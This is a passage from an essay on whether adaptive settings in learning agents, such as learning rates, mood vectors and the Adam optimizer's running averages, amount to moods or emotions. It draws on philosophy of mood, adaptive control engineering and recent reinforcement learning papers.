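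The theory remains influential but is not settled. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues (2024) mention later support for it, including a study in which blocking noradrenaline impaired people's performance when events were unexpected. But they consider the experimental evidence far from complete and describe a rival theory in which acetylcholine balances uncertainty within a context against uncertainty between contexts.

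Lee and colleagues also built an agent that computes its settings from two uncertainties:

α = E / (E + A)  and  β = 1 / E

Here E is the agent's uncertainty about a lever's average payout (for β, the agent averages E over the levers), and A is how much the payouts vary around that average. With E at 0.2 and A at 1.8, α is 0.1 and β is 5. If a change in the payouts raises E to 1, α rises to 0.36 and β falls to 1, so the agent learns faster and explores more. The agent estimates E by training several learners side by side and measuring how much they disagree. If they all agree on an outdated figure, E will be too low, which will make α too low as well. An α of 0.1 could equally come from an E of 1 and an A of 9, so α alone does not determine how uncertain the agent is.

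### Covarying with something and having the job of indicating it

A robot's processor may slow down in hot rooms, so that the robot learns less per hour. Its learning speed then covaries with the temperature, but nobody designed it to, and nothing in the robot uses the connection. A smoke alarm covaries with smoke and also has the function of detecting it, so it can be wrong, as when shower steam sets it off. Fear of a dog is also directed at a particular animal, whereas the alarm sounds the same whatever is burning.

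Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, suggests that some moods resemble the alarm. She adopts a teleosemantic theory, which derives the content of a state from its function. On her version, developed from the work of the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a state has content if it meets two conditions:

1. The mechanisms that produce such states have the function of bringing about a certain response whenever some condition holds.
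2. Such states normally carry the information that the condition holds.

"Normally" here refers to how such states worked in the past, on the occasions that help explain why they persisted, not to how they usually work. The information can be weak, since the state need only make the condition more probable. Pain meets both requirements, because it goes with injury and gets the injured person to respond. The signal that makes an eye blink also meets them, so Price's standard for content is not very demanding.

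In Price's main example, Annie comes home irritable and snaps at her colleague Bill when he phones about work. Price suggests that irritability serves to prepare people for surroundings in which others are more likely than usual to offend them. Its content is roughly that offensive treatment has become more likely in the near future. Apprehension has a similar content about threats. Annie's mood may well be accurate if it comes from a day of provocations or from expecting a call from her difficult father, but it may be an illusion if it comes only from too much coffee.

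On this account, irritability can be sensible. Suppose that 5% of evening calls from work are inconsiderate, and that a brusque tone is four times as likely in an inconsiderate call as in a considerate one. If Bill sounds brusque, the chance that his call is inconsiderate is 17%. During a bad week in which 30% of such calls are inconsiderate, the chance rises to 63%. Annie would be right to need less evidence that week before getting angry, as she does when irritable. Price also considers the possibility that the mood only draws Annie's attention to Bill's lack of consideration and away from the urgency of his problem. In that case, the mood causes her anger without justifying it.

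Price offers this as a possibility worth investigating and admits that claims about the functions of moods are hard to establish. *‘Fearish’ Moods*, a reply to her, builds on some of her insights but concludes that moods are not about anything. That position is open to anyone who thinks a mood can prepare a person for trouble without representing it, much as a callus prepares a hand for work.

Price assigns the content to the state that sets off a mood, not to all the changes that the mood involves. In Lee's agent, the corresponding state is E, and the shift in α is a response to it. But a simpler agent might have no separate state like E, and might just move α a tenth of the way towards the size of the latest error after each outcome. Its α would then determine how fast it learns and also be its only record of how unpredictable things have been, so if anything in that agent represents changeability,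 α does.

### When is a learning rate mistaken?

If a programmer fixes α at 0.4, that value may be inefficient, but like a fixed β, it doesn't misrepresent the levers, because it doesn't depend on them.

By contrast, suppose the simpler agent plays a lever that pays 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Its errors average 0.5 in size, so α will hover around 0.5 indefinitely, although the odds never change. This value of α is accurate if its function is to indicate that recent errors have been large, but wrong if its function is to indicate that the odds are changing.

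Price's theory gives a reason to prefer the second reading, at least where the rule survived because faster learning helped when payouts changed. Large errors alone don't make faster learning useful. The fifty-fifty lever will keep producing them even after the agent knows the odds and has nothing more to learn from them. When the agent learns faster there, it mistakes expected uncertainty for unexpected uncertainty, in Yu and Dayan's terms.

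A setting can also be mistaken without being inefficient, and vice versa. When the agent turns to a lever that always pays what it expects, δ is zero, so even a badly mistaken α does no harm. Conversely, α may rise because the payouts really are changing, yet not rise enough to keep up with them. Price points out that moods may be triggered very easily, so that most episodes of irritability are false alarms. The mechanism could still be worth having if missing an offence does more harm than getting angry over nothing.

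However, this account depends on history. A newly written rule that has never run has no past successes to give it a function in Price's sense. The programmer's intention could give it one, but α would then have content in much the way a fuel gauge does, because of what someone built it to show.

### Two theories that tie feeling to uncertainty

Changeability can be good or bad for an agent, so a setting that represents it still seems to lack valence. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, try to derive valence from the way uncertainty changes. They start from free energy, a quantity that is never lower than how surprising an agent's sensations are, given its model of the world. Under simplifying assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error. If F is free energy, then

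valence = −dF/dt

so valence is negative while errors are growing and positive while they are shrinking. Negative valence raises the learning rate and positive valence lowers it.

Joffily and Coricelli also define several emotions by whether the change in error is speeding up or slowing down. If the error falls from 8 to 7 to 5, the fall is speeding up, and the agent hopes. If it falls from 8 to 5 to 4, the fall is slowing down, and the agent is happy. When the error is rising, the agent is afraid if the rise is speeding up and unhappy if it is slowing down. Their simulated agent used valence to adapt to unexpected changes, without estimating volatility as Behrens's ideal learner does.

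In this theory, valence adjusts the learning rate α, so feeling and the learning rate are linked but not identical. If valence stopped adjusting α, the agent would have the same valence and a constant α. The definition of valence also implies that a series of ever larger unexpected windfalls would have negative valence, although most people would be delighted by them. Joffily and Coricelli replace desired states with expected ones, so they could say that an animal expects at some deeper level to do well, and that windfalls fulfil this expectation. They allow one event to have positive valence at one level of the agent's model and negative valence at another. But unless they specify which level determines how the agent feels, the theory can fit almost any reaction to a windfall.

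In *What is mood?*, Clark, Watson and Friston (2018) propose that emotions reflect short-term changes in precision, which is how confidently the brain can predict the consequences of its actions. A mood is a longer-term expectation about that precision. They suggest that the brain encodes this expectation in the set-points of neuromodulator systems, which govern how strongly it responds to prediction errors. A mood would therefore be a setting with content, roughly that the world is predictable or that it isn't. Sizer, by contrast, held that moods are settings because they don't represent anything.

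Clark and colleagues describe mood disorders by how predictable a person expects things to be and how certain she is of that expectation. In depression, she is certain that the world is unpredictable and beyond her control. In mania, she is equally certain that it is predictable and under her control. In anxiety, she expects unpredictability but is unsure of it, so she keeps trying and failing to resolve the uncertainty. The certainty in depression would explain why good news does so little for a severely depressed person. Because the expectation concerns predictability in general, they also suggest that predictability in other parts of life can protect people from the effects of trauma.

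A situation can be predictable and still be bad. A prisoner may know exactly what tomorrow will bring and be miserable for that reason. Clark and colleagues could reply that what matters is confidence in the results of one's own actions, but the prisoner may also be quite confident that nothing he does will help. They first characterise depression as certainty about an uncertain world, and later as excessive precision about the *negative* consequences of action. The later description fits the prisoner better, but only because it specifies that the expected consequences are bad. Their paper is a theoretical review, and they propose testing the theory by using prediction errors to change people's moods. *How mood tunes prediction* offers a related account in which mood reflects whether errors are expected to grow or shrink, which is closer to the idea of mood as momentum.

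### Why the setting still lacks an emotion's object

Content of this kind makes a setting more like a mood, because it is general, concerns the agent's surroundings and can go out of date. Price notes that irritability can be inappropriate because it lasts too long. An α that stays high long after the payouts have settled is inappropriate in the same way.

But Annie's irritability does not represent Bill, whereas her anger represents what he did and moves her to do something about it, such as intimidating him. Her irritable mood made her quicker to get angry, and the phone call then made her angry at Bill.

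Even fear without an object differs from a mood on Price's account. She imagines Dannie, who wakes in a panic and cannot say what she is afraid of. Dannie's fear represents a threat as already present and gives her an urge to escape. Apprehension, which is a mood, would represent a threat as more likely than usual and leave her ready to run, but without the urge. Price thinks experiments could test this difference. There is evidence that people in objectless panic do feel a strong urge to flee, although researchers disagree about whether the urge is part of the panic or a reaction to how unpleasant it is. An α of 0.4 makes the agent learn quickly from whatever happens next, but it neither represents a present danger nor gives the agent an urge to do anything.

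A less global setting might have a particular object. Lee's agent computes a separate α for each action in each situation, so the α for lever A could represent lever A as uncertain. But representing a lever as uncertain is different from representing it as dangerous or offensive, and the agent could have the same α for a lever whose rewards keep increasing. To fear lever A, it would also have to represent what the lever might do as bad for the agent.

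## What does emotional modulation have that ordinary adaptive control lacks?

Engineers began building machines that change their own settings about forty years before Doya linked such changes to emotion. They did so mainly for aircraft, because a fast plane handles so differently at different speeds and heights that an autopilot with fixed settings can fly it well only over a narrow range. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces an early definition to Drenick and Shahbender, who wrote in 1957 that an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A learning agent whose α rises after bad predictions fits that definition. If an adaptive autopilot has no emotions, the agent needs something more than adaptive control to have them.

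### Three ways to retune a controller

Gain scheduling sets a controller's gain from a table that the designer works out in advance. The gain is how strongly the controller responds to an error, for example how far an autopilot moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, when the nose is one degree too low. Air pushes on the elevator about four times as hard when the plane flies twice as fast, so the autopilot might move it 2 degrees per degree of error at 100 metres per second, but only half a degree at 200. The autopilot looks up the gain for the current airspeed without checking whether that gain is working. *Adaptive LFT control of a civil aircraft* warns that such controllers can perform badly when ice forms or when a faulty sensor stops reporting the airspeed.

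Model-reference adaptive control does check. The designer supplies a model of how the machine should respond, and the controller adjusts itself to close the gap. Suppose a drone is carrying an unusually heavy parcel. According to the model it should be climbing at 2 metres per second, but it is climbing at 1.5, so the error e is −0.5. The MIT rule, published in 1958, changes the controller's setting θ at the rate

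dθ/dt = −k e (∂e/∂θ)

where k sets the speed of adaptation and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error changes when θ does. If k is 0.2 and each extra unit of θ adds 1 metre per second to the climb, θ starts rising by 0.1 per second. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that this rule can make a machine unstable when the adjustments lag behind the measurements, so later designers worked from proofs of stability instead. Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy, in *Design of a Model Reference Adaptive Controller for an Unmanned Air Vehicle*, pair an ordinary controller for normal flight with an adaptive one for abnormal conditions.

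A self-tuning regulator estimates how the machine it controls works and derives its settings from that estimate. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) credits the term "self-tuning" to Åström and Wittenmark in 1973. For example, an oven's regulator might estimate that each unit of heat raises the temperature by 2°C. To gain 10°C it supplies 5 units, but the oven is fuller than usual and warms by only 5°C. The regulator lowers its estimate part of the way, to 1.5°C per unit, and supplies 3.3 units for the remaining 5°C instead of the 2.5 units it would have supplied under the old estimate.

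### The case for dropping the word

Someone who knows the rule for α and the agent's past errors can work out every change in α and its effect on learning. Calling the agent anxious doesn't improve those predictions, just as calling an autopilot calm adds nothing to knowing that its gain dropped from 2 to 0.5. On the deflationary view, the control description covers everything the setting does, so calling it an emotion explains nothing further.

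The history of engineering supports this argument. Gros identified exploring and exploiting modes with moods, but around 1960 Feldbaum had pointed out that a controller for an unfamiliar machine must combine probing, which reveals how the machine behaves, with caution, which keeps it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that machine learning researchers discuss much the same problem as exploration and exploitation. They also mention a 1992 paper titled *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*. If that title is right, the whole learning agent is an adaptive controller, and a rule that adjusts α is a second adaptive controller that tunes the first.

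Still, a complete description at one level doesn't rule out a true description at another. Water can be fully described as molecules and still be boiling. Researchers who identify emotion with metalearning can likewise say that emotion turned out to be a form of control. But physicists could identify boiling with the behaviour of molecules because the molecules accounted for what everyone already knew about boiling, such as the bubbles and the steam. A theory that identifies fear with a control process must also account for what everyone knows about fear, which is that it is unpleasant and hard to ignore, takes over body and mind together, and usually concerns something that matters to the frightened person.

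The deflationist therefore has to consider whether ordinary controllers have these features too.

### Good and bad

Valence is the obvious candidate, since an elevator gain of 0.5 is neither good nor bad. The autopilot with the lookup table seems to lack anything like valence, because nothing in the table marks flying at 200 metres per second as better or worse than 100.

The drone is a harder case because its controller computes how far the climb falls short of the model and works to remove the shortfall. By the 1957 definition, every adaptive control system has some measure of better and worse performance. If valence is only a signal that things are going badly, together with a tendency to change whatever is causing it, the drone has valence. But the valence belongs to the error e, not the setting θ, because θ could reach the same value in a drone that was flying perfectly.

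In 1990, the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier described affect as part of a control system. In their theory, one feedback loop reduces the distance between a person and her goal. A second loop monitors how fast that distance is shrinking and compares this with the rate she needs or expects. She experiences the difference between the two rates as affect. Suppose a student has to write four pages a day to finish an essay on time. She is pleased on Monday when she writes five, although most of the essay is still ahead of her, and uneasy on Thursday when she writes two, although she is much closer to the end.

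If Carver and Scheier are right, something can be only a control quantity and still count as affect, and the contrast between emotional modulation and adaptive control is badly drawn. Engineers have also started to build such quantities deliberately. Chelu and Precup (2025) add a mood-like momentum term to the updates of a reinforcement learning agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), so that recent departures from expectation influence later updates.

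This supports the view that emotions are control quantities more than the view that they are settings. In Carver and Scheier's theory, affect is the error in the second loop, and the person responds to it by adjusting her effort, which corresponds to the setting. They even expected people who are ahead of schedule to ease off, so the same good feeling could go with a lower setting.

If we read the theory as a definition, it also makes affect too easy to have. A satellite navigation system can compare a driver's progress with the rate she needs to arrive by six o'clock, but few people would say it is relieved when the traffic clears. Carver and Scheier were explaining when people feel good or bad, and they could take it for granted that people feel something. We can use their theory to decide which quantity to look for in a creature with affect, but finding that quantity in a device isn't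 enough to show that the device has affect.

### Interrupting everything else

Herbert Simon, who worked on both psychology and early artificial intelligence, gave emotion a different role, which was to interrupt the mind's current task when something urgent comes up. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he argued that a mind that can attend to only a few things at a time needs such a mechanism. A program that finishes one goal before starting the next would keep looking for food while a predator approached. Simon concluded that the mind must watch for urgent conditions more or less continuously and be able to suspend whatever it is doing when it notices one.

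Simon's theory predicts that practice reduces emotion. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with experience she combines the two tasks and needs fewer interruptions. Simon thinks dealing with other people stays emotional for longer because they are the least predictable part of most people's surroundings.

Changing β does not interrupt an agent in this way, because it only strengthens or weakens the preferences the agent already has. Raising β would favour escape over eating only if the agent already valued escape more. So interruption separates emotion in Simon's sense from a global change of setting.

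But interruption doesn't distinguish emotion from ordinary adaptive control. Simon's example is EPAM, a computer program that simulated people learning lists of syllables from a rotating drum. When a new syllable appeared, the program could stop learning the old one and attend to it. Simon presented this as a rudimentary form of the mechanism, but few people would call it emotion. He also lets a strong enough need for food interrupt other goals in the same way, though hunger is not usually classed as an emotion. He said that "emotion" covers varied phenomena and that his theory probably misses the emotion people feel when listening to music.

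The psychologist Nico Frijda proposed a stronger version of the idea, which he called control precedence. In his account, an emotion keeps interrupting, and tends to take priority even when the person tries to do something else. For example, a man who has decided that worrying about a medical test is pointless finds himself worrying about it again ten minutes later. *Mental Perturbance*, by Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, treats such repetitive thought as an important and neglected part of emotional episodes, and connects it with insomnia and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

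Engineers can also build persistence into machines. Some trains brake automatically after passing a red signal and don't let the driver release the brakes until the train has stopped. A defender of Frijda might reply that the driver and the brakes are separate systems, whereas the worrying man is resisting his own thoughts. Yet a computer can get into a similar state when a high-priority process keeps restarting and leaves other programs no time to run. Technicians call this a fault, and the loss of control isn't enough to make it a case of worry.

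### One state that changes many settings

Fear changes attention, memory, heart rate and the readiness to run all together. This coordination is central to Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, in which a single signal puts the whole mind into one mode. They place themselves in a tradition that includes Simon, in which emotions arise as disturbances when goals conflict or are interrupted. The best argument that coordination distinguishes emotion from ordinary adaptive control is that the changes are more useful together. A faster heart is of little use without the readiness to run, and an animal that had to make each change separately would make some of them too late.

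Any phone with a low-power mode has coordination of this kind. When the battery runs down, the phone dims its screen, slows its processor and checks for messages less often. One state triggers all these changes, which serve one purpose and settle a conflict between goals, since the phone cannot both stay bright and last until evening. *Walking the Weight Manifold* goes further by making a neural network's weights depend smoothly on a variable that describes the context, so that changing this variable selects a different effective set of weights.

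An emotional person can also improvise. A woman who hears a door open in an empty house may lock the bedroom, ring a neighbour or pick up a poker, while a phone with a low battery works through a fixed list of ways to save power. But this difference comes from the beliefs and plans her emotion can draw on. A phone connected to a good planning program might improvise too, and that alone would give us little reason to call its low battery an emotion.

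### Something at stake

The drone's shortfall is bad by the standard of a model that somebody else wrote. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) begin by observing that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. Living things have to keep their bodies within the limits that life requires, a process called homeostasis, and Man and Damasio think that an intelligent machine should likewise have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They suggest that such a machine might acquire motivation and something equivalent to feeling. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that, in their view, feelings signal a need for repair, so a robot would have to be vulnerable and monitor its internal state.

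Unlike the others, this proposal specifies for whom a bad state is bad. It also explains why a person's fear usually matters to her in a way that a gain setting does not matter to an autopilot.

Regulation alone is easy to build. Man and Damasio illustrate their article with the homeostat, a machine by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. It had four connected units, and whenever one drifted outside its limits, it switched to new settings at random until the whole machine was stable again. Man and Damasio also cite a 2009 paper titled *The homeostat as embodiment of adaptive control*. But Ashby's machine had nothing at stake, because going outside its limits did it no harm.

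A car engine is a better counterexample. Many engines have a sensor that detects knock, a form of faulty combustion that can destroy the pistons, and a controller that delays the spark when knock occurs. The controller protects the engine it belongs to from damage. Man and Damasio could say that the goal still belongs to the manufacturer, who put it there. But natural selection put the drive to survive into animals, and a designer would have to put it into a soft robot, so "its own goal" can't mean a goal that the machine chose for itself.

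It might mean that the system pursuing the goal stops existing if it fails. An animal's brain does not survive the loss of its heart, while the engine's controller would probably survive the loss of the pistons. This criterion is clear, and present machines mostly don't meet it, because people can copy a program and restart it. It is less clear why regulation should become emotion just because the system can't be restarted. Man and Damasio are right to say only that suitable machines *might* acquire something like feeling.

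If stakes do matter, the control description omits what the agent stands to lose, even when its predictions are perfect. Two agents could raise their learning rate α by the same rule after the same errors, with the same effect on learning, even though one needs good predictions to stay alive and the other is playing a game that restarts.

### Feeling

Simon assumed that feelings come from the bodily arousal that often follows an interruption, and concentrated instead on what the interruption does. Man and Damasio describe feelings as a mental expression of the state of life in the body.

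If feeling only requires a system to monitor its body and act on the result, it does not distinguish emotional modulation from ordinary adaptive control. Cars would count as feeling, because they monitor their oil pressure and temperature, summarise the results and limit their power when the engine gets too hot. If feeling also requires experience, nobody has built an ordinary control system that feels, but there is also no way to show that an adaptive setting in a machine comes with experience. Some philosophers add that the system must represent its own state, which a hyperparameter such as α does not do by itself.

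Feeling is therefore the hardest difference for the deflationist to explain away, but the least useful for deciding which machines have emotional modulation. Requiring emotional modulation to be felt also has an awkward consequence, because a person's irritability would not count as emotional until they noticed it. Gros avoids this problem by separating an emotion's function from the experience of it, but then feeling can't be what distinguishes emotional modulation from ordinary adaptive control.

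### One agent, described twice

Fumarola and Ruan's *Mood Manifolds* provides a good test case because its agent, MC-PPO, has an explicit "mood vector". MC-PPO adapts PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The vector consists of three numbers: a gain on reward, a gain on the penalty for hazards, and a temperature that sets how random the agent's choices are. The agent trains under many different vectors. The researchers then freeze every weight in the network, and after that only the vector changes how the agent plays a given situation.

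The agent scores each option as reward gain × expected reward − cost gain × expected cost. Suppose a short route past a ghost has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4, while a detour has 6 and 0.5. With a reward gain of 2 and a cost gain of 0.25, the short route scores 19 and the detour 11.9. With a reward gain of 1 and a cost gain of 2, the short route scores 2 and the detour 5. Lowering β cannot reverse the order. The mood vector is closer to Vinckier and colleagues' finding that people's moods shifted the relative weight of gains and losses.

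In a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, one frozen policy produced these results:

| Mood | Reward gain | Cost gain | Temperature dial | Average return | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 141 | 2.4% |
| Seeking | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 167 | 5.8% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 132 | 0.9% |
| High reward, high caution | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 158 | 1.6% |

Fumarola and Ruan also changed the vector during play. An alarm went off when the agent's estimate of future costs rose above a threshold, and a controller then moved the vector from a seeking setting to a cautious one over ten steps. The typical distance to the nearest ghost rose from 2.4 to 5.8 cells, and the chance of a collision after the alarm fell from 6.1% to 1.7%. In a second game, with lava and monsters, deaths after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the agent lost 9.6% of the remaining reward.

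In terms of moods, the agent starts out greedy and reckless, is frightened by a close call, and then turns cautious, avoiding ghosts and giving up some of the food. If it becomes too cautious, it freezes, which Fumarola and Ruan report as one of the method's failure modes.

In gain-scheduling terms, the agent's scheduling variable is the predicted cost, which has the same role as airspeed in an aircraft controller. When the predicted cost passes a threshold, the controller replaces one set of three gains with another. The network has already learned how to act under each set. A very high cost gain makes nearly every nearby square score badly, so the agent stays where it is.

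The mood description is quicker to grasp, and someone who had never seen the equations could use it to guess that the agent would take the long way round. But it can also lead to wrong guesses. A frightened animal usually calms down gradually, and a run of good luck cheers people up. MC-PPO's vector has no such tendencies and stays wherever the controller sets it. Unlike the tested models of human mood, the vector also doesn't track how well things have been going.

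The control description does better on the last row of the table. Doubling both gains made the agent safer and earned it more reward than the neutral setting, and "keen but careful" doesn't explain why. In the training objective, doubling both gains doesn't change the balance between reward and cost, but it reduces the relative weight on randomness. A less random agent should run into fewer ghosts, which is probably at least part of the explanation, though Fumarola and Ruan did not test it separately.

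MC-PPO clearly has coordination, one of the proposed differences, because one alarm changes three settings. The alarm redirects the agent without suspending its goal of collecting food. The cautious vector isn't a bad state for the agent to be in, and a collision only ends an episode. Fumarola and Ruan make no claim about emotion. They call the vector an interface for steering the agent, not a literal model of the brain's neuromodulators.

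Fumarola and Ruan were bolder at first, and in the slides for *Knobs of the Mind* (2025) they claimed a direct mapping from dopamine and serotonin receptors to their three gains. The machine learning conference ICML lists the work by Ruan, Fumarola and Torres as an Amazon expo demonstration. In an earlier upload of *Mood Manifolds*, they trained each of 36 moods separately from fresh weights, yet said a user could switch moods by rewriting three numbers. The caption to their graph of such a switch describes the curves as illustrative. The latest version includes a short proof that rewriting the numbers has no effect if the frozen policy doesn't take them as input, and it uses an agent of that kind as a negative control. The results in the table come from the redesigned agent, whose policy does take them as input.

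### Stress as a learning rate

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, makes a stronger claim, that a functional counterpart of emotion is what present learning agents lack. EILS has three signals. Curiosity tracks how badly the agent predicts what will happen next and adjusts exploration, and confidence tracks how steady its value estimates are and limits how far the policy can change at once. Stress is a running average of bad surprises, which raises the learning rate:

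stress ← 0.95 × stress + 0.05 × max(0, −δ)

α = base rate × [1 + 5 tanh(stress)]

Tanh levels off at 1, so α can reach six times its base value. Only bad surprises count towards stress, so a run of windfalls would not raise it. Tiwari also defines a "homeostatic deficit", the distance of the three signals from their ideal values, and likens it to discomfort. This deficit might have given the agent something at stake, but the published training procedure never uses it.

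Tiwari reports results for two tasks, averaged over five runs. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and after 500 episodes gravity roughly triples and the pole doubles in mass. EILS recovered in 45 episodes. Ordinary PPO never recovered, but its learning rate had by then decayed almost to zero, so it had little chance. EILS also failed when the effect of stress was switched off, which suggests that its base rate was too low for the new conditions. With stress active, the stress level stayed at about 4 after the recovery, which kept the learning rate α at nearly six times the base rate. An agent with its learning rate fixed at that higher level from the start might have done as well, but Tiwari did not test one.

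In the other task, a maze with a single reward, EILS succeeded 88.7% of the time, against 12.4% for PPO and 55.2% for PPO with a standard novelty bonus. Tiwari attributes this to curiosity but did not run EILS without it. Tiwari also says that exploration falls once the agent has learned an area, but the formula makes it rise. Tiwari describes a third task, in which the rewards for two keys swap, but gives no results for it. The suggestions that EILS could reduce false statements and repetition in language models are also untested.

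None of these experiments tests whether the signals are emotions. If Tiwari had called stress "average shortfall", the results would have been the same. Litchiowong uses grander names, proposing an agent whose controls are called Persona, Ego, Shadow and Self, after Carl Jung's theory of the mind. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) describes earlier attempts to give agents psychological disorders as hand-tuning the rewards and then labelling the behaviour.

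An emotional name could still be useful if it led researchers to an effect they would not have expected from the control description. Tiwari warns that an agent too sensitive to stress may overreact to noise, mistaking chance failures for a change in its environment. Someone familiar with anxiety might have predicted this, but so might an engineer who had set an adaptive controller's gain too high.

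## If adaptive settings are moods, does the Adam optimizer have moods?

Tiwari called a signal that adjusts one learning rate "stress", but engineers don't use emotional terms for the step sizes that Adam adjusts in a neural network. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) counts Adam among the most commonly used optimizers. If adapting to circumstances were enough to make a setting a mood, a large language model would have billions of moods at once during training, one for each parameter.

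Critics can turn this into a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something absurd:

1. Any setting that governs how a system learns or chooses, and that changes with the system's circumstances, is a mood.
2. Adam's step sizes govern how a network learns, and they change with the network's recent history.
3. So Adam's step sizes are moods.
4. But Adam's step sizes are not moods.

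Most people would respond by giving up the first premise, that every adaptive setting is a mood. They could still hold that all human moods are adaptive settings, just as all whales are mammals although most mammals are not whales. But anyone who defends this view has to say what distinguishes moods from other adaptive settings, in a way that excludes Adam without also excluding people.

### How Adam adjusts its steps

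To train a network, an engineer measures its error on some examples and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how steeply the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Plain gradient descent subtracts α times the gradient from the weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each weight instead. For a weight w with gradient g, they are:

a ← b1 a + (1 − b1) g

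s ← b2 s + (1 − b2) g²

So a averages the recent gradients and s averages their squares. Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so after t steps Adam divides a by 1 − b1^t and s by 1 − b2^t. It then uses these corrected values to change the weight:

w ← w − α a / (√s + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The decay rates b1 and b2, which papers usually write as β₁ and β₂, are unrelated to the inverse temperature β. Kingma and Ba recommend α = 0.001, b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.999. With these decay rates, a reflects roughly the last ten gradients and s roughly the last thousand.

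*Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes Adam as roughly a combination of momentum and RMSprop. Momentum provides *a* and keeps a weight moving in the direction it has been going, while RMSprop provides *s* and adapts the step size.

To see what the second part does, suppose one weight's gradient stays at 10 and another's stays at 0.1. Their values of √s settle at 10 and 0.1, so their effective step sizes, α/√s, are 0.0001 and 0.01. The first weight's step size is a hundred times smaller, so both weights end up moving by 0.001 at each step.

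Suppose the second weight gets a single gradient of 10 after thousands of gradients of 0.1. Its step size immediately drops from 0.01 to about 0.003. If all its later gradients are 0.1, the step size recovers to only about 0.0046 after a thousand steps. We might describe a similar response in an animal as lasting wariness after a shock.

Adam also moves a weight less when its gradients often change sign. If they alternate between 1 and −1, a stays close to zero while s stays at 1, and the weight moves about a twentieth as far at each step as it would if they were all 1. Kingma and Ba call a/√s a signal-to-noise ratio, though they say they are using the term loosely. The ratio typically shrinks as the weights approach good values, so the steps get smaller without a preset schedule.

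The second premise seems true, even if a defender objects that α, b1 and b2 are Adam's real hyperparameters and never change. Every rule for adjusting a setting has fixed numbers of its own. For example, Tiwari's stress signal has a fixed decay rate of 0.95, yet the learning rate it controls still adapts. Kingma and Ba also describe Adam as computing "individual adaptive learning rates" for different parameters.

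### The equation for mood

The tested models of human mood suggest a better reply for the defender. They treat mood as a running record of how things have gone, so an adaptive step size is the wrong kind of quantity to be a mood. But Adam also keeps a running record of past gradients, which weakens this reply.

The rule for mood that Eldar and colleagues published moves m a fraction η of the way towards the latest reward prediction error δ. It can also be written:

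m ← (1 − η) m + η δ

If b1 = 1 − η, this mood update is the same as Adam's rule for a, with δ in place of g. Adam's usual b1 of 0.9 corresponds to an η of 0.1. With η at 0.1, three good surprises of size 1 would move a neutral mood to 0.1, 0.19 and then 0.271. Three gradients of 1 would produce the same values of a before Adam corrects for starting at zero. That correction has almost disappeared after fifty steps.

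*The pursuit of happiness*, a study of habituation and comparison, also reports that this line of research formalises mood as a moving average of reward prediction errors. The forgetting factor in the models that Carrillo and colleagues compared works much like Adam's b1.

*Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making* (Chelu and Precup, 2025) uses the connection to design agents, and shows that a mood-like momentum term lets an agent reach the best policy in fewer updates. In simulations, momentum helped most where few routes connected one situation to another and the agent had to plan far ahead. The benefit persisted despite errors in the agent's value estimates, up to a point.

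*Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (Chelu and Precup, 2024) details a similar method, in which the agent updates its policy as if each action were worth its latest estimated value plus a multiple of the change since the previous estimate. If an action's estimated value has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 and the multiple is 1, the agent treats the action as worth 0.9. The abstract describes the method in terms of momentum and never mentions mood. Chelu and Precup also say there that the method includes earlier uses of momentum on a policy's parameters as a special case, and their examples of those uses include agents that rely on Adam. If momentum in a policy is mood-like in general, it is hard to see why Adam's would not be.

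Their work doesn't imply that Adam has moods, though. They write of "mood-like mechanisms" and hope that the model will yield testable predictions about how mood affects learning in animals. Just as a program that models digestion doesn't digest anything, a program can help explain mood without having any.

### Where the match ends

If two things follow the same equation, that is weak evidence that they are the same kind of thing. A cup of tea at 80°C in a 20°C room may lose a tenth of the temperature difference each minute, cooling to 74°C and then to 68.6°C. Its temperature follows the rule for m, with room temperature in place of δ, but nobody thinks the tea has a mood. Whether a running average is a mood therefore depends on what it averages.

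Eldar's m averages reward surprises, which are positive when things go better than expected. Adam's a averages gradients, whose signs show only which way to move a weight. In some networks, an engineer can reverse the sign of every weight leading into and out of one artificial neuron without changing the network's outputs. The gradients for those weights then reverse too, and so do Adam's averages. If a positive average were a good mood, this would turn a good mood bad even though the network performed as well as before.

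Adam also differs from Eldar's animal in that it keeps a separate average for each weight, while the animal has one mood for everything. If the animal kept a separate average for each fruit tree, a surprise at the first tree would not change its estimate of the second, and mood would no longer serve the purpose this theory gives it.

These differences separate mood from most of Adam's averages, but not all. Many reinforcement learning agents use a neural network to estimate the value V of each situation. Suppose the network's last step adds the same constant, c, to every estimate, and the designer trains the network to reduce ½δ², treating the reward and the value of the next situation as given. Raising c slightly lowers δ by the same amount, so the gradient for c is −δ. Adam's running average of this gradient is therefore the running average of reward surprises across all situations, with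 its sign reversed.

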